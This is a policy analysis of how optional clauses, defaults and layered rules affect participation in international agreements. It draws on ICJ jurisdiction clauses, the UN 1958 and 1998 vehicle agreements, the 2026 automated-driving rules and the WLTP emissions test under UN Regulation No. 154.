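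Good evidence supports part of this explanation. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, surveyed 239 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General since 1945, of which 89 gave the ICJ some form of advance jurisdiction. The kind of clause depended heavily on the treaty's subject. Of twelve treaties on crime concluded between 1989 and 2005, ten had an opt-out clause. Most environmental treaties since 1985 had an opt-in clause, and none of those in the sample went further than that.

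Vermeer and Akande give plausible reasons for the difference. Treaties on terrorism or trafficking mostly target private criminals, so a government has less reason to fear being taken to court itself. Environmental disputes can involve complicated science and damage spread over many countries, and governments seem to prefer regular reporting and expert committees to lawsuits. The comparison between 80% and 5% is therefore partly a comparison between crime and the environment. The gap between 95% and 80% has a similar problem, since the silent clauses are mostly older.

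It is still hard to believe that subject explains everything. For that to be true, about three quarters of governments would have to accept the Court in crime treaties and reject it in environmental ones. But 74 states, a little under 40% of the UN's members, have made general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with other states that have done the same. Many of these declarations have exceptions, but they are hard to square with the idea that 95% of governments object to the Court hearing environmental cases. (Some of these states may have thought a second declaration unnecessary, in which case the 5% understates how many are willing.)

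The Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations also make ICJ jurisdiction opt-in, but each does so through an optional protocol, a separate document that a state must join to accept it. Seventy states have joined the diplomatic protocol and 52 the consular one. Nearly every state belongs to the main diplomatic convention, so more than a third of its parties have opted in, compared with an average of 5% when the opt-in is a clause inside the treaty. The difference may also arise because states care more about protecting their diplomats, and every state both sends and receives them.

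Galbraith found the same pattern within human rights treaties, where the subject varies less. The Convention against Torture lets individuals complain to a UN committee only if their state has accepted an article allowing this, while the disability convention puts individual complaints in a separate protocol. On average, states have joined such protocols at much higher rates than they have accepted opt-in articles. Galbraith attributes this to salience, meaning that a separate document gets noticed. This is good evidence that presentation affects what governments accept, but it isn't evidence about defaults, because a state that does nothing stays out in both cases.

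Habit also weakens the idea that negotiators match each clause to the support they expect. Vermeer and Akande observe that drafters tend to copy a standard clause across treaties in the same field, so they may not judge support afresh each time. Peacock (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, offers a reason copying might be useful. The same experts often advise governments on whether to sign several related treaties, and they may prefer familiar designs even when better ones exist. But copied clauses may still reflect what states wanted when the first treaty in the field was drafted.

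Hyvarinen writes that Galbraith's result holds after accounting for other possible factors. The default probably explains a substantial part of the 75-point gap, but these comparisons can't show how much.

### Why governments might follow the default

Van Aaken describes two explanations from Galbraith. Officials may tend to stick with the default, as people generally do, or they may act on the expectation that the public at home will. Psychologists have mostly studied this tendency in individuals, and van Aaken warns that it may not apply in the same way to states, where advisers, ministries and parliaments can correct each other's mistakes or make them worse.

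A lack of staff may matter as much. Van Aaken suggests that small and poor countries often have too few people to check other states' reservations and decide whether to object. The same shortage could keep a state from making an opt-in declaration for decades, even if no one in the ministry has a view on it.

The default hardly matters, however, for governments with a settled policy. China says it makes reservations to compulsory dispute settlement "without exception", and the United States almost always opts out too. Vermeer and Akande list another seventeen states that nearly always do the same, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

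The default probably also matters less for costly technical rules. Accepting the Court's jurisdiction has no consequences for a government until another state sues, and few of the treaties with such clauses have ever produced a case. An emission limit costs manufacturers money from the day it applies, so they have a strong reason to alert their government. The opt-out rule for new UN Regulations under the 1958 Agreement may still bind governments that aren't paying attention, but a 75-point effect would be surprising.

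According to Hyvarinen's summary, Galbraith advises negotiators who want a strong treaty to avoid opt-in clauses and use opt-outs or ordinary reservations instead, falling back on optional protocols if they can't get either. Opt-outs also help commitments last. A state can usually opt out only when it signs or joins. If it doesn't, it can't escape the clause later without leaving the whole treaty, whereas a state that did opt out can accept the Court's jurisdiction at any time.

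### Whether opt-outs bring in members

Galbraith's acceptance rates describe states that have already joined a treaty, so they don't show how many joined because of the option. Vermeer and Akande think drafters include opt-outs because a significant share of states won't accept the Court and might otherwise not join. That is plausible, but a state that uses an opt-out might have joined without one.

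A treaty that lets states opt out of the Court's jurisdiction might attract 100 members. At the average rate, 80 of them would accept jurisdiction and 20 would opt out. If the drafters remove the opt-out and all 20 stay away, the treaty loses 20 members and the Court still has jurisdiction over the same 80 states. If 10 of the 20 join anyway, the Court gains jurisdiction over 10 more states and the treaty loses 10 members. The opt-out is clearly worth having in the first case, but in the second its value depends on whether the drafters care more about the Court's jurisdiction or about membership.

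China's record suggests that both cases occur. Despite its stated policy, China appears to have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in two treaties, one on civil aviation and one on investment disputes. A government may accept a clause it dislikes if it would lose enough by staying outside the treaty.

Bernauer and colleagues' study of environmental treaties also offers some indirect evidence. They found that treaties with a dispute settlement procedure had about 29% more ratifications, and they suggest that countries value clear procedures. When they separated the kinds of procedure, the significant increase came from clauses that send disputes to an outside body such as the ICJ. But they count the climate convention as having dispute settlement, although its ICJ clause is opt-in and almost none of its parties has accepted it. Many of the other clauses were probably opt-in too, given what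 Vermeer and Akande found about environmental treaties, so countries may not have minded them because they could avoid going to court.

Earlier research provides more direct evidence. Bernauer and colleagues cite several works as showing that more countries ratify treaties with flexibility provisions and escape clauses, which let a state suspend an obligation in difficult circumstances. Those works support the insurance view, though at least one concerns only a single cooperative effort.

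### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Drafters add options where they expect trouble, and treaties on difficult subjects attract fewer members anyway. A researcher who simply compares treaties with and without options may therefore mistakenly conclude that options drive states away.

Suppose an option adds 10 members to a treaty on an easy subject and 30 to a treaty on a hard one. Suppose also that drafters include it in two of ten treaties on easy subjects and eight of ten on hard ones.

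| | Without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| Easy subject | 8 treaties, 150 members each | 2 treaties, 160 members each |
| Hard subject | 2 treaties, 60 members each | 8 treaties, 90 members each |
| Average membership | 132 | 104 |

The option raises participation in every treaty, but treaties with it average 28 fewer members than those without it. Comparing treaties that were equally hard to negotiate would show the true effect. In practice, researchers can record a treaty's subject, but they can't easily record how close its negotiators came to giving up.

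Failed negotiations make the problem worse, because a treaty that would have collapsed without an option has no version without it to compare. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never be negotiated or may never produce a treaty, so their data omit these cases. An option that rescued such a treaty would have brought in all of its members, but a comparison with easier treaties would hide that effect.

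The same problem affects estimates of how much depth reduces participation. Negotiators may weaken targets until most countries can accept them, and the remaining targets will then appear to deter few countries. Bernauer and colleagues think they probably underestimate the deterrent effect of specific targets for this reason. To correct for it, they would need a factor for each of the eight treaty features that influenced whether negotiators included the feature but did not otherwise affect ratification, and they consider it impossible to find all eight.

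They argue that the bias can't be very large. If negotiators had tailored every treaty to suit everyone, all the treaties would have similar numbers of members, but membership ranges from 1 to 180. Their main results also hold when they look separately at richer and poorer countries, larger and smaller ones, and democracies and autocracies. This evidence rules out perfect tailoring, but partial tailoring would be enough to distort the estimates.

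Selection can also make options look more effective than they are. A conference that badly wants every country to join may offer options and aid while also applying diplomatic pressure. If researchers don't measure the aid and the pressure, they will credit the options with members that joined for other reasons. The bias in the invented example is probably more common, since difficulty is the usual reason for adding an option, but nobody has measured both biases.

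### Joining and doing something about it

These studies suggest that countries do not always avoid demanding treaties, that setting different requirements for different states can reduce the conflict between wide participation and strict terms, and that the wording of an option can greatly change how many states accept the stricter commitment. Options probably also bring in some states that would otherwise stay out, but none of these comparisons can reliably show how many.

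Even a reliable figure would only count ratifications, and a treaty can be widely ratified while requiring little. The climate convention had 170 ratifications in the data used by Bernauer and colleagues, who describe its obligations as minor, mostly concerning reporting and review. A country may also ratify a treaty mainly for the aid. Sometimes that aid changes what countries do, as with the Montreal Protocol's fund, which helps poorer countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a count of ratifications doesn't show whether the aid had this effect.

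The court clauses raise the same doubt about formal acceptance. Vermeer and Akande report that no case has ever reached the ICJ through an opt-in clause inside a main treaty. Opt-out clauses bind many more states, but accepting the Court's jurisdiction may still change nothing if no dispute arises or no state wants to sue. Downs and colleagues object that states may join and comply without changing what they do, so their objection would stand even if every study had found that options double membership. Answering it requires evidence on which rules countries actually applied and when they changed them.

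## UN vehicle agreements: choosing which rules to apply

The two UN vehicle agreements provide some of this evidence because countries must tell the United Nations which rules they apply. Both let countries choose their rules, but only the 1958 Agreement requires countries that apply the same rule to recognize each other's approvals under it.

### How a UN Regulation takes effect

A committee of all the parties to the 1958 Agreement votes on each draft of a new UN Regulation, which needs four-fifths of the votes cast to pass. The UN Secretary-General then notifies every party, and they have six months to respond. The United Nations text of the Agreement gives each party three choices. A party can object, in which case the regulation won't bind it and its objection counts towards blocking the draft for everyone. It can accept the draft but announce that it won't start applying the regulation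 yet, which doesn't count towards blocking the draft. If it does nothing, it must apply the regulation as soon as it takes effect.

A draft UN Regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of the parties object. The Agreement had 62 parties in mid-2026, so blocking a draft would take 13 objections. The EU can do this alone because it casts the votes of its 27 member states. Since no UN Regulation passes unless the EU allows it, the EU's record of applying them is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks.

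A party can later decide to apply a regulation it had declined, and the regulation binds it 60 days after it gives notice. To stop applying one, it must give a year's notice, and the approvals it has already issued generally stay valid. The Agreement forbids every reservation except one about arbitration of disputes, so a party can decline a whole regulation but can't write its own exception to a particular clause.

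Mutual recognition relies on the authority that issues the approval. A company that wants to sell a new headlamp takes the design to an authority in a country that applies the headlamp regulation. The authority checks the lamp and the factory's ability to keep making it to the same standard. Every other country that applies the regulation must then admit the lamp without testing it again. The authority must review the factory's controls at least every three years. If another country finds lamps that fail the regulation, it tells the authority and may ban them until the company fixes the problem. If the company hasn't done so after three months, or six at most, the authority must withdraw the approval.

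A country can take part without having such an authority. Australia belongs to the Agreement but issues no approvals of its own, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that collects the vehicle forum's documents.)

### What countries chose when they joined

A country that joins the Agreement makes the same kind of choice about all the existing regulations at once. Countries' choices range from none of the regulations to nearly all of them, according to the joining declarations published by the United Nations and, for Uzbekistan, the record in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

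| Party | Year of joining | Regulations it accepted on joining |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1998 | 78 |
| Japan | 1998 | 5 |
| Australia | 2000 | None |
| South Africa | 2001 | All but 78 |
| New Zealand | 2001 | 36 |
| Andorra | 2023 | 8 |
| Viet Nam | 2023 | None |
| Uzbekistan | 2025 | All but 11 |

Austria, Belgium, Poland, South Korea, Thailand and Türkiye also joined without accepting any regulation, which makes eight such parties. A party in this position can still vote on new regulations, but not on amendments to regulations it doesn't apply. The number of parties is therefore a poor guide to how many countries share any particular rule. Japan's original list had three regulations in common with New Zealand's and none with Andorra's. If those lists were still current, a Japanese approval would have no effect in Andorra.

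Many of the lists are out of date, and countries have mostly moved towards applying more regulations. Austria, Belgium and Poland now apply UN Regulations as members of the EU. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Australia reported in March 2025 that it had started to apply a number of regulations in December 2024, almost 25 years after joining. The EU first treated UN Regulations as alternatives to its own directives, and said it might withdraw from any that differed from them. EU law now requires some of the regulations and keeps others as alternatives (European Commission, 2025). We would expect this shift if the insurance view is right. But it took decades, and as the EU's rules and the UN Regulations converged, the regulations may have changed as much as the EU's rules did.

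The EU's declaration also shows that a country may want an option because its own rule is stricter. Britain, then a member, had its own motorcycle helmet standard. The EU exempted Britain from the UN helmet regulation until July 2000, or until the EU joined an amended version at least as strict as the British standard, whichever came first. As the terms view recommends, the exemption had an end date and a condition that would end it sooner.

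Some countries seem to have accepted every regulation by default. Of the nine countries that joined between 2018 and 2025, six (Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda) appear on the UN's list without any declaration. If they made none, the treaty binds them to every regulation that existed when they joined, and the numbering of the regulations now runs past 180. It is unlikely that all six governments studied these regulations and wanted every one. The pattern resembles Galbraith's finding about defaults in World Court clauses. Manufacturers would normally warn a government about a costly technical rule, but a country with few carmakers has few companies to warn it. The declarations record only legal duties, and a government that accepted a regulation by default may never enforce it.

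### Revision 3 and older versions of a rule

The UN circulated a third revision of the 1958 Agreement in December 2016, and the revision took effect nine months later. Its preamble says the parties wanted to attract more members and set up a system for approving whole vehicles.

Revision 3 lets a party keep approving products under earlier versions of a regulation. Suppose a lamp regulation has had three versions, and one country's factories can meet only the first. That country may keep approving lamps under the first version, but other countries generally don't have to accept them. It must also admit foreign lamps approved under the third version. Its manufacturers therefore compete with the newest lamps at home and are shut out of much of the export market, which gives them a reason to catch up. However, old versions have no general expiry date, so a country whose manufacturers sell only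 at home can use one indefinitely.

The Agreement sets stricter terms for new technology. A party may approve a product that breaks a requirement of a regulation if the product uses a technology that the regulation doesn't cover. The party must first win a four-fifths vote of the other parties applying the regulation, and each approval covers a single type of vehicle or part.

The Agreement gained eleven parties between September 2017 and April 2026, after Revision 3, compared with six in the same length of time before the revision. They include Cambodia and Mongolia, whose accessions appear in GlobalAutoRegs and in United Nations' *Mongolia* (2026). Several of the new parties are developing countries in Asia and Africa, which might value older versions.

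This fits the insurance view, but the numbers are small and there are other explanations. Japan and the forum's secretariat repeatedly encouraged Cambodia to take part in the forum's work, and may have encouraged other countries too. Also, countries could join while declining every regulation long before 2017, so Revision 3 did not create the easiest way to join. Viet Nam joined that way even after the revision.

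### Whole vehicle approval as a new package

Suppose a company wants to export a car covered by 50 UN Regulations, and the importing country applies 40 of them. The company must still meet national requirements in the other ten areas, and these will differ from one country to the next. Each country's choice may be reasonable, but together these choices remove much of the benefit of common rules.

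UN Regulation No. 0 sets out International Whole Vehicle Type Approval, an attempt to reunify the separate rules. An authority combines the approvals for a car's brakes, lamps and other parts into one approval for the whole car. Only those of these whole-car approvals at the highest level of strictness carry a right to mutual recognition.

But Regulation No. 0, which packages other regulations into a single approval for the whole vehicle, is itself optional. Uzbekistan accepted nearly every UN Regulation when it joined in October 2025, but No. 0 was among the eleven it declined. Whole vehicle approval can therefore reduce differences only among countries that already want to reduce them. Regulation No. 0 also needs frequent updating. The Council of the EU (2024) describes a seventh series of amendments, which added new transitional provisions, and the forum had an eighth on its agenda in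 November 2025.

### An agreement without mutual recognition

The United States and Canada belong to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, so they could have joined the 1958 Agreement but never did. The 1998 Agreement gave them and other self-certifying countries a way to write common rules without mutual recognition. The United States signed it on 25 June 1998, the day it opened for signature, and became a party thirteen months later.

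The treaty's drafters clearly thought that three parties mattered most. The treaty would take effect once five parties had joined, including the European Community, Japan and the United States. If that didn't happen within fifteen months, it would take effect once eight parties had joined, including at least one of those three. The three did not all join in time. The United Nations record of accessions shows that Russia became the eighth party on 26 July 2000, and the treaty took effect 30 days later.

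Of the 40 parties to the 1998 Agreement, 34 also belong to the 1958 Agreement. The other six are Canada, China, Cyprus, India, Tajikistan and the United States, though Cyprus applies many UN Regulations anyway as a member of the EU. The looser agreement therefore brought in four very large car markets that had stayed outside the stricter one, and it doesn't seem to have drawn members away from the stricter one. This is some of the clearest evidence for the insurance view. But we can't tell from this comparison whether the United States would eventually have accepted the 1958 Agreement if it had been the only one available.

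Securing this participation meant accepting weaker obligations. The parties adopt a GTR by consensus, so any party that is present can block it. Under the United Nations text, a party that blocks a GTR must explain why in writing within 60 days, or it is counted as having voted in favour. Each party that voted for the GTR must then try to decide quickly whether to write it into national law, but the treaty sets no deadline. A party that hasn't decided after a year must report on its progress then and every year until it decides.

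A party can adopt the GTR, decline it, or admit products that meet it without changing its own law. It can also repeal a GTR it has adopted, after giving notice and reasons. A party that abstained or was absent from the vote doesn't have to consider the GTR. Some GTRs also contain their own options.

### What happened to the global regulations

Counting how many GTRs each party has put into law would show whether this process leads to common rules. The forum's secretariat began tracking this in a status document in 2007, but many entries depend on reports that parties have been slow to send. In June 2014 only some parties had met their duty to report, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1998 Agreement* (2014). GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1998 Agreement* (2025) records that the committee was still asking for these reports eleven years later, noting that carmakers need the information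 to know what certification each country requires.

A count based on this record would not distinguish countries that did nothing from countries that acted but didn't report it. The missing reports are still a bad sign, because annual reporting is about the lightest duty a treaty can impose, and parties that neglect it are unlikely to feel much pressure from the duty to decide quickly.

Pedestrian protection shows how long a decision can take. GTR No. 9, which dates from 2008, sets tests for how badly the front of a car injures a pedestrian's head and legs. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* lists no American requirement on pedestrian protection, only a proposal to bring GTR No. 9 into US law, made in September 2024, sixteen years after the GTR. The EU has had requirements since 2005, before the GTR existed, so the 1998 Agreement can't be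 given much credit for those either. The EU now applies its requirements through a UN Regulation.

The United States has also offered its own standards as models for future GTRs. A national rule can stay on a list of candidates for five years at a time, and is removed once a GTR covers the same subject. According to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United States asked in 2020, and again in 2025, to keep its standards on lamps and on car brakes on the list for another five years.

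At a meeting of the parties to the 1998 Agreement in November 2015, the carmakers' association OICA responded to a paper by the EU, Japan and the United States on how to make the agreement work better. OICA complained that a product that complies with a global technical regulation (GTR) has no guarantee of acceptance in a country that hasn't fully written the GTR into national law, whether as a requirement or as an alternative to one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Comments on the Trilateral White Paper* (2015) reports that the parties responded by forming a drafting group.

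OICA described the treaty accurately, since its drafters had deliberately left out mutual recognition. But the complaint also shows why manufacturers have less reason to press for a GTR than for a UN Regulation. A UN Regulation opens several markets as soon as their governments apply it. A GTR saves a manufacturer money only when each government has separately finished its own rulemaking and reached much the same result. If the terms view is right, uptake should be slower under the 1998 Agreement, and pedestrian protection fits that prediction. One rule is weak evidence, though, and US rulemaking can be slow for reasons unrelated to treaties.

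### Automated driving under both agreements

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the same technical requirements for automated driving as both a GTR and a draft UN Regulation. The rules cover systems that do all of the driving, not those that only assist a driver. Because the text is the same under both agreements, it should eventually be easier to see what mutual recognition adds here than in the case of pedestrian protection.

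The rules rely more on safety procedures than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of audited procedures covering the driving system from design to retirement. It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads, then write a safety case, a structured argument from this evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Once the vehicle is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report its performance, and the vehicle must record safety data. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News.

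This approach leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever reads the safety case, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same one, whereas two laboratories that measure the same exhaust pipe should get nearly the same number. Under the UN Regulation, the conclusion of the authority that grants the approval will count everywhere. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft also belonged to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle. The British representative answered that they belonged only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore look for the most lenient authority. A receiving country that disagreed could still use the Agreement's procedure for products that break the rules, but it would have to show a breach, which is harder when the rule requires a convincing argument than when it sets a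 number.

The forum is trying to limit such differences with a guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft that explains the requirements and the evidence that would satisfy them, so that authorities apply them consistently. The draft resembles the profiles that accompany telecommunications standards, but it seems to be only advisory.

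### Who voted, and whether safety suffered

Twelve parties voted for the GTR: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. AFP, carried by CTV News, reported 13 votes in favour. It also reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in the vote on the UN Regulation and approved it unanimously.

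The twelve votes cover 26 of the 1998 Agreement's 40 parties, because the EU voted on behalf of fourteen member states that are also parties. The other fourteen parties, including India, Malaysia and South Africa, abstained or don't appear in the record of the vote. Because they didn't vote for the GTR, they have no duty under the Agreement to do anything about automated driving.

Richard Damm, who chairs the working party that prepared the rules, told AFP that bringing in all the major markets had not weakened them. "This regulation is not a compromise on safety," he said. On the dilution view, we would expect weaker rules, because each party could have blocked the GTR and the easiest way to satisfy all of them is to ask for less. It is hard to tell who is right from the requirements alone, because "no unreasonable risk" can be a demanding standard or an empty one, depending on the authority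 that applies it. A change to an emission limit would be easier to judge, since anyone could compare the old number with the new one.

The forum may have avoided a compromise on the level of safety by not fixing the level precisely. This could be sensible, since the technology changes so quickly that a precise test might soon be out of date. The motoring federation FIA, which welcomed the rules, wrote in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they should count as the start of a framework rather than as proof that the technology works. The drafting group has another three years to continue its work.

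### What the rules leave to each country

The rules cover whether a vehicle is safe enough to sell and leave much of its use to national law. OICA welcomed them in March 2026 but asked for more harmonised rules on how people may use automated driving. Traffic laws also differ between countries, and a manufacturer must show that its system obeys them. Even with an approval, a car trained to drive in Germany will need some changes before it can drive in Britain.

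The GTR also lets each country choose between type approval and self-certification. The same text could produce quite different results depending on the method, because under self-certification no authority has to agree with the safety case before the car goes on sale.

China's industry ministry says it is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the GTR and add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). A Level 3 system drives itself but may prompt a person to take over, while a Level 4 system needs no one to take over within the conditions it was designed for. The standards will also strengthen requirements on training and informing users. China's representative told the forum about the plan in January, five months before China voted for the GTR.

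Since the 1998 Agreement expressly allows stricter national rules, China is not breaking it. The effect on trade will depend on the details. If China only specifies how a manufacturer should prove something the GTR already requires, a foreign company faces extra paperwork and testing. If it requires particular equipment or behaviour, the company may have to build a different car. Even then, the GTR could have brought China's rules closer to other countries' than they would otherwise have been, since China is using the text as its starting point and, by Xinhua's account, led the drafting of its core content.

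The United States has committed itself to less. In January 2026 its vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comment on the draft GTR, including any conflicts with existing American standards. The notice, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), says that parties are expected to start incorporating "parts or all" of a GTR into their national systems. Under this wording, a country can choose which parts of the rule to adopt as well as whether to adopt it.

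Two days after the vote in Geneva, NHTSA proposed changes to its brake standard in connection with autonomous vehicles. It also withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a programme on the safety and transparency of vehicles with automated driving systems, according to the law firm Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Neither action puts the GTR into American law. Sidley describes a more ambitious, long-term NHTSA project to identify performance metrics for automated driving. If that project produces numerical pass marks while other countries rely on safety cases, a manufacturer may have to satisfy two different kinds of rule.

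These choices matter a great deal because many robotaxis are in China and the United States. Fleets there more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by AFP. Neither country belongs to the 1958 Agreement, so approval under the new UN Regulation will not entitle a car to enter either market.

The UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, had not yet taken effect in early December 2026. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote, but the United Nations notice, dated 30 July, keeps the objection period open until the end of January 2027. Unless 13 or more parties object by then, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote, the regulation will take effect on the day it is adopted. The Secretary-General must then publish a list of the parties that objected or chose not to apply it yet, which will show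 which governments are prepared to accept one another's judgment about a driverless car.

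## The worldwide emissions test for cars: options inside a single rule

Countries can also apply the same regulation and still follow different rules. The EU and Japan do this with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a laboratory test of emissions and fuel use that the vehicle forum adopted as GTR No. 15 in March 2014. A car or van drives on rollers at a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments collect its exhaust. The result for each gas is its mass divided by the distance driven, in grams or milligrams per kilometre.

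### What the drafters left open

The United Nations' *Global technical regulation No. 15* (2014) contains no emission limits. The drafters expected limits to differ between regions for the foreseeable future, because countries differ in development, population density and what they can spend on cleaner engines. They still hoped to agree on common limits eventually. They planned to finish the test itself by 2014, cover matters such as durability and emissions on real roads by 2018, and then work on limits and reference fuels from 2018, with no end date set.

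The EU largely set the timetable, because its own laws called for a more realistic test by 2014. Some details for electric and hybrid cars weren't ready, so the drafters postponed those as well. If they had insisted on settling the limits first, the EU would probably have gone ahead with its own test.

The drafters also limited the regulation to a core group of light vehicles and encouraged parties to extend the test to others. They did this because a party that adopts a GTR must apply it to every vehicle within its formal scope, so a country that objected to testing one kind of vehicle might have rejected a broader regulation altogether. The narrow scope gives countries much the same freedom as an optional clause, but someone counting the options in the text would miss it.

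Parties also choose some of the test conditions. The main test is run at 23°C, which is warmer than the average in many countries, and cars generally use more fuel in the cold. According to *Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP)*, a reference page on the test, each party can pick a temperature that represents its climate. The laboratory tests one car from a group of similar models at both temperatures, then corrects the whole group's carbon dioxide figures by the ratio of the two results. The EU chose 14°C. If the tested car emits 3% more at 14°C than at 23°C, every model in its group gets a 3% higher figure in the EU. A country with a warmer reference temperature would add less.

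### Four phases or three

The choice with the largest effect is probably how much of the driving pattern to use. The drafters built the pattern from driving data collected in the EU and Switzerland, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States, weighted by each region's share of the world's driving. They cut the data into short trips and combined these at random into many candidate patterns. They then picked the one that best matched the data as a whole, so the pattern is an average that doesn't match any one country's traffic.

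For all but the least powerful cars, the pattern has four phases. The EU uses all four, while Japan leaves out the fastest. Japan had a good reason to drop it, because that phase peaks at 131 km/h, above every speed limit in Japan. The last two rows of this table are derived from the figures for each phase on the reference page.

| Part of the test | Duration (seconds) | Distance (km) | Average speed with stops (km/h) | Top speed (km/h) |
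|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 590 | 3.10 | 18.9 | 56.5 |
| Medium | 433 | 4.76 | 39.5 | 76.6 |
| High | 455 | 7.16 | 56.7 | 97.4 |
| Extra-high | 323 | 8.25 | 92.0 | 131.3 |
| All four phases (EU) | 1,801 | 23.27 | 46.5 | 131.3 |
| First three phases (Japan) | 1,478 | 15.01 | 36.6 | 97.4 |

The extra-high phase takes only 18% of the time but covers 35% of the distance. Since results are per kilometre, a car's four-phase result is

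0.645 × (its average over the first three phases) + 0.355 × (its result in the extra-high phase).

Suppose an ordinary petrol car emits 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre over the first three phases and 130 in the fastest one. Its result is 120 in Japan and about 124 in the EU. A hybrid saves most of its fuel in stop-and-go traffic, so suppose it emits 100 grams over the first three phases and 130 in the fastest. Its result is 100 in Japan and about 111 in the EU. The same hybrid therefore looks 17% cleaner than the petrol car in Japan but only 10% cleaner in the EU. (The emissions are invented, but the distances are those in the table.)

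Dropping the fast phase can raise the result for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. The test starts with a cold engine, and a petrol car's catalytic converter hardly works until it warms up, so much of the pollution can come out in the first few minutes. Without the fast phase, the test is 15 kilometres long instead of 23, so the same start-up pollution adds 55% more to the per-kilometre result.

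Here are two invented cars, with a limit of 60 milligrams per kilometre on both versions of the test.

| | Extra pollution from the cold start (mg) | Rest of the first three phases (mg/km) | Extra-high phase (mg/km) | Three-phase result | Four-phase result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 660 | 20 | 20 | 64 (fails) | 48 (passes) |
| Car B | 300 | 30 | 90 | 50 (passes) | 64 (fails) |

As with the limits in Germany's motorcycle draft, neither version is stricter for every car, so comparing the EU's limit with Japan's reveals little by itself.

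### The choice in 2015

The GTR gave Europe and Japan a common test method but not mutual recognition. Mutual recognition required the forum to turn the GTR into a UN Regulation, which would need emissions limits.

In June 2015 the European Commission proposed having several levels inside one regulation (*Transposition of GTR No. 15 (WLTP) into type-approval EU Regulations*). Level 2 would have the strictest limits from any region, and every party applying the regulation would have to accept approvals at that level. Level 1a would have the limits then in force under an older UN Regulation, and level 1b would have other limits, such as Japan's. Parties could accept approvals at these lower levels but wouldn't have to. The Commission called this a first step towards full harmonization.

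The European Commission's *Transposition of the WLTP GTR into a UN Regulation* (2015) sets out the two routes the forum had by November. On the first, the UN Regulation would copy EU law, and other countries would write their own rules, borrowing whichever parts they liked. The second was the layered regulation. The EU preferred the second because it could bring countries closer together in the medium and long term and would probably allow the test to become part of whole vehicle approval. Japan and Switzerland agreed, as did the carmakers' association OICA in principle, and the forum chose the layered regulation.

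Japan probably had little reason to prefer the first route, which would have kept its test in national law, outside the system of UN approvals. With layers, a Japanese authority can issue approvals at the European level, and a European authority at the Japanese one, so a manufacturer can do its testing and paperwork at home. But the receiving country does not have to accept such an approval. The layers let each region keep its existing rules while taking on very few new obligations.

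OICA had doubts about the top level because its experts had trouble working out which combination of requirements would be the worst case for a given car, as Cars A and B illustrate. The Commission replied that the regulation would rank the top level above the regional levels but wouldn't rank the regional levels against each other. This avoided an argument about whether Europe's or Japan's requirements were stricter, but the top level still had to cover both. OICA also warned that whole vehicle approval would recognise only the top level, so the drafters had to make sure that manufacturers could meet it.

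### Regulation No. 154 and its top level

The result was UN Regulation No. 154, which the forum's emissions working party approved in January 2020. Its structure was new, so the working party commissioned a guide for users, UNECE's *WLTP* (2020). The regulation's Level 1A reproduces the EU's emissions rules as they stood when the regulation was adopted, and Level 1B reproduces Japan's. Level 2 is the harmonised level and the only one that counts towards whole vehicle approval.

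Mutual recognition generally covers only the latest version of a UN Regulation, so the drafters have had to make sure that Level 2 remains the latest. In 2021 they proposed adding limits on the number of soot particles to Level 1B, which required a new version of the regulation. By itself, that regional text would have become the latest version, and Level 2 would have lost its right to recognition. The drafters therefore prepared another version, the 03 series of amendments, to follow it. According to UNECE's *UN R154* (2022), they did this to keep Level 2 as the latest version. Of the 56 parties applying the regulation, 39 were present for the vote in March 2022, and 37 voted in favour with none against.

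Those 56 parties are most of the Agreement's members, but the figure doesn't show which level each of them uses.

EU law refers to Regulation No. 154 instead of copying it out, but only to Level 1A. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) explains that the other regional level, 1B, doesn't use the EU's four-phase test. Australia's Department of Infrastructure (2024) accepts the technical requirements of either Level 1A or Level 2 and doesn't mention Level 1B. A Japanese manufacturer therefore can't rely on its home-market approval to satisfy the Australian rule, even though both countries belong to the 1958 Agreement.

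No count of approvals by level seems to be public, so it is unclear how many manufacturers use Level 2, but probably few need it. A model sold only in Europe needs Level 1A approval, and one sold only in Japan needs Level 1B. A model sold in both could get a single Level 2 approval, but it would have to meet the stricter of the two regions' requirements on every point. Two regional approvals cost more in testing and paperwork but may allow a cheaper car. Level 2 makes most sense for a model that already nearly meets both sets of rules, or for a company that wants whole vehicle approval.

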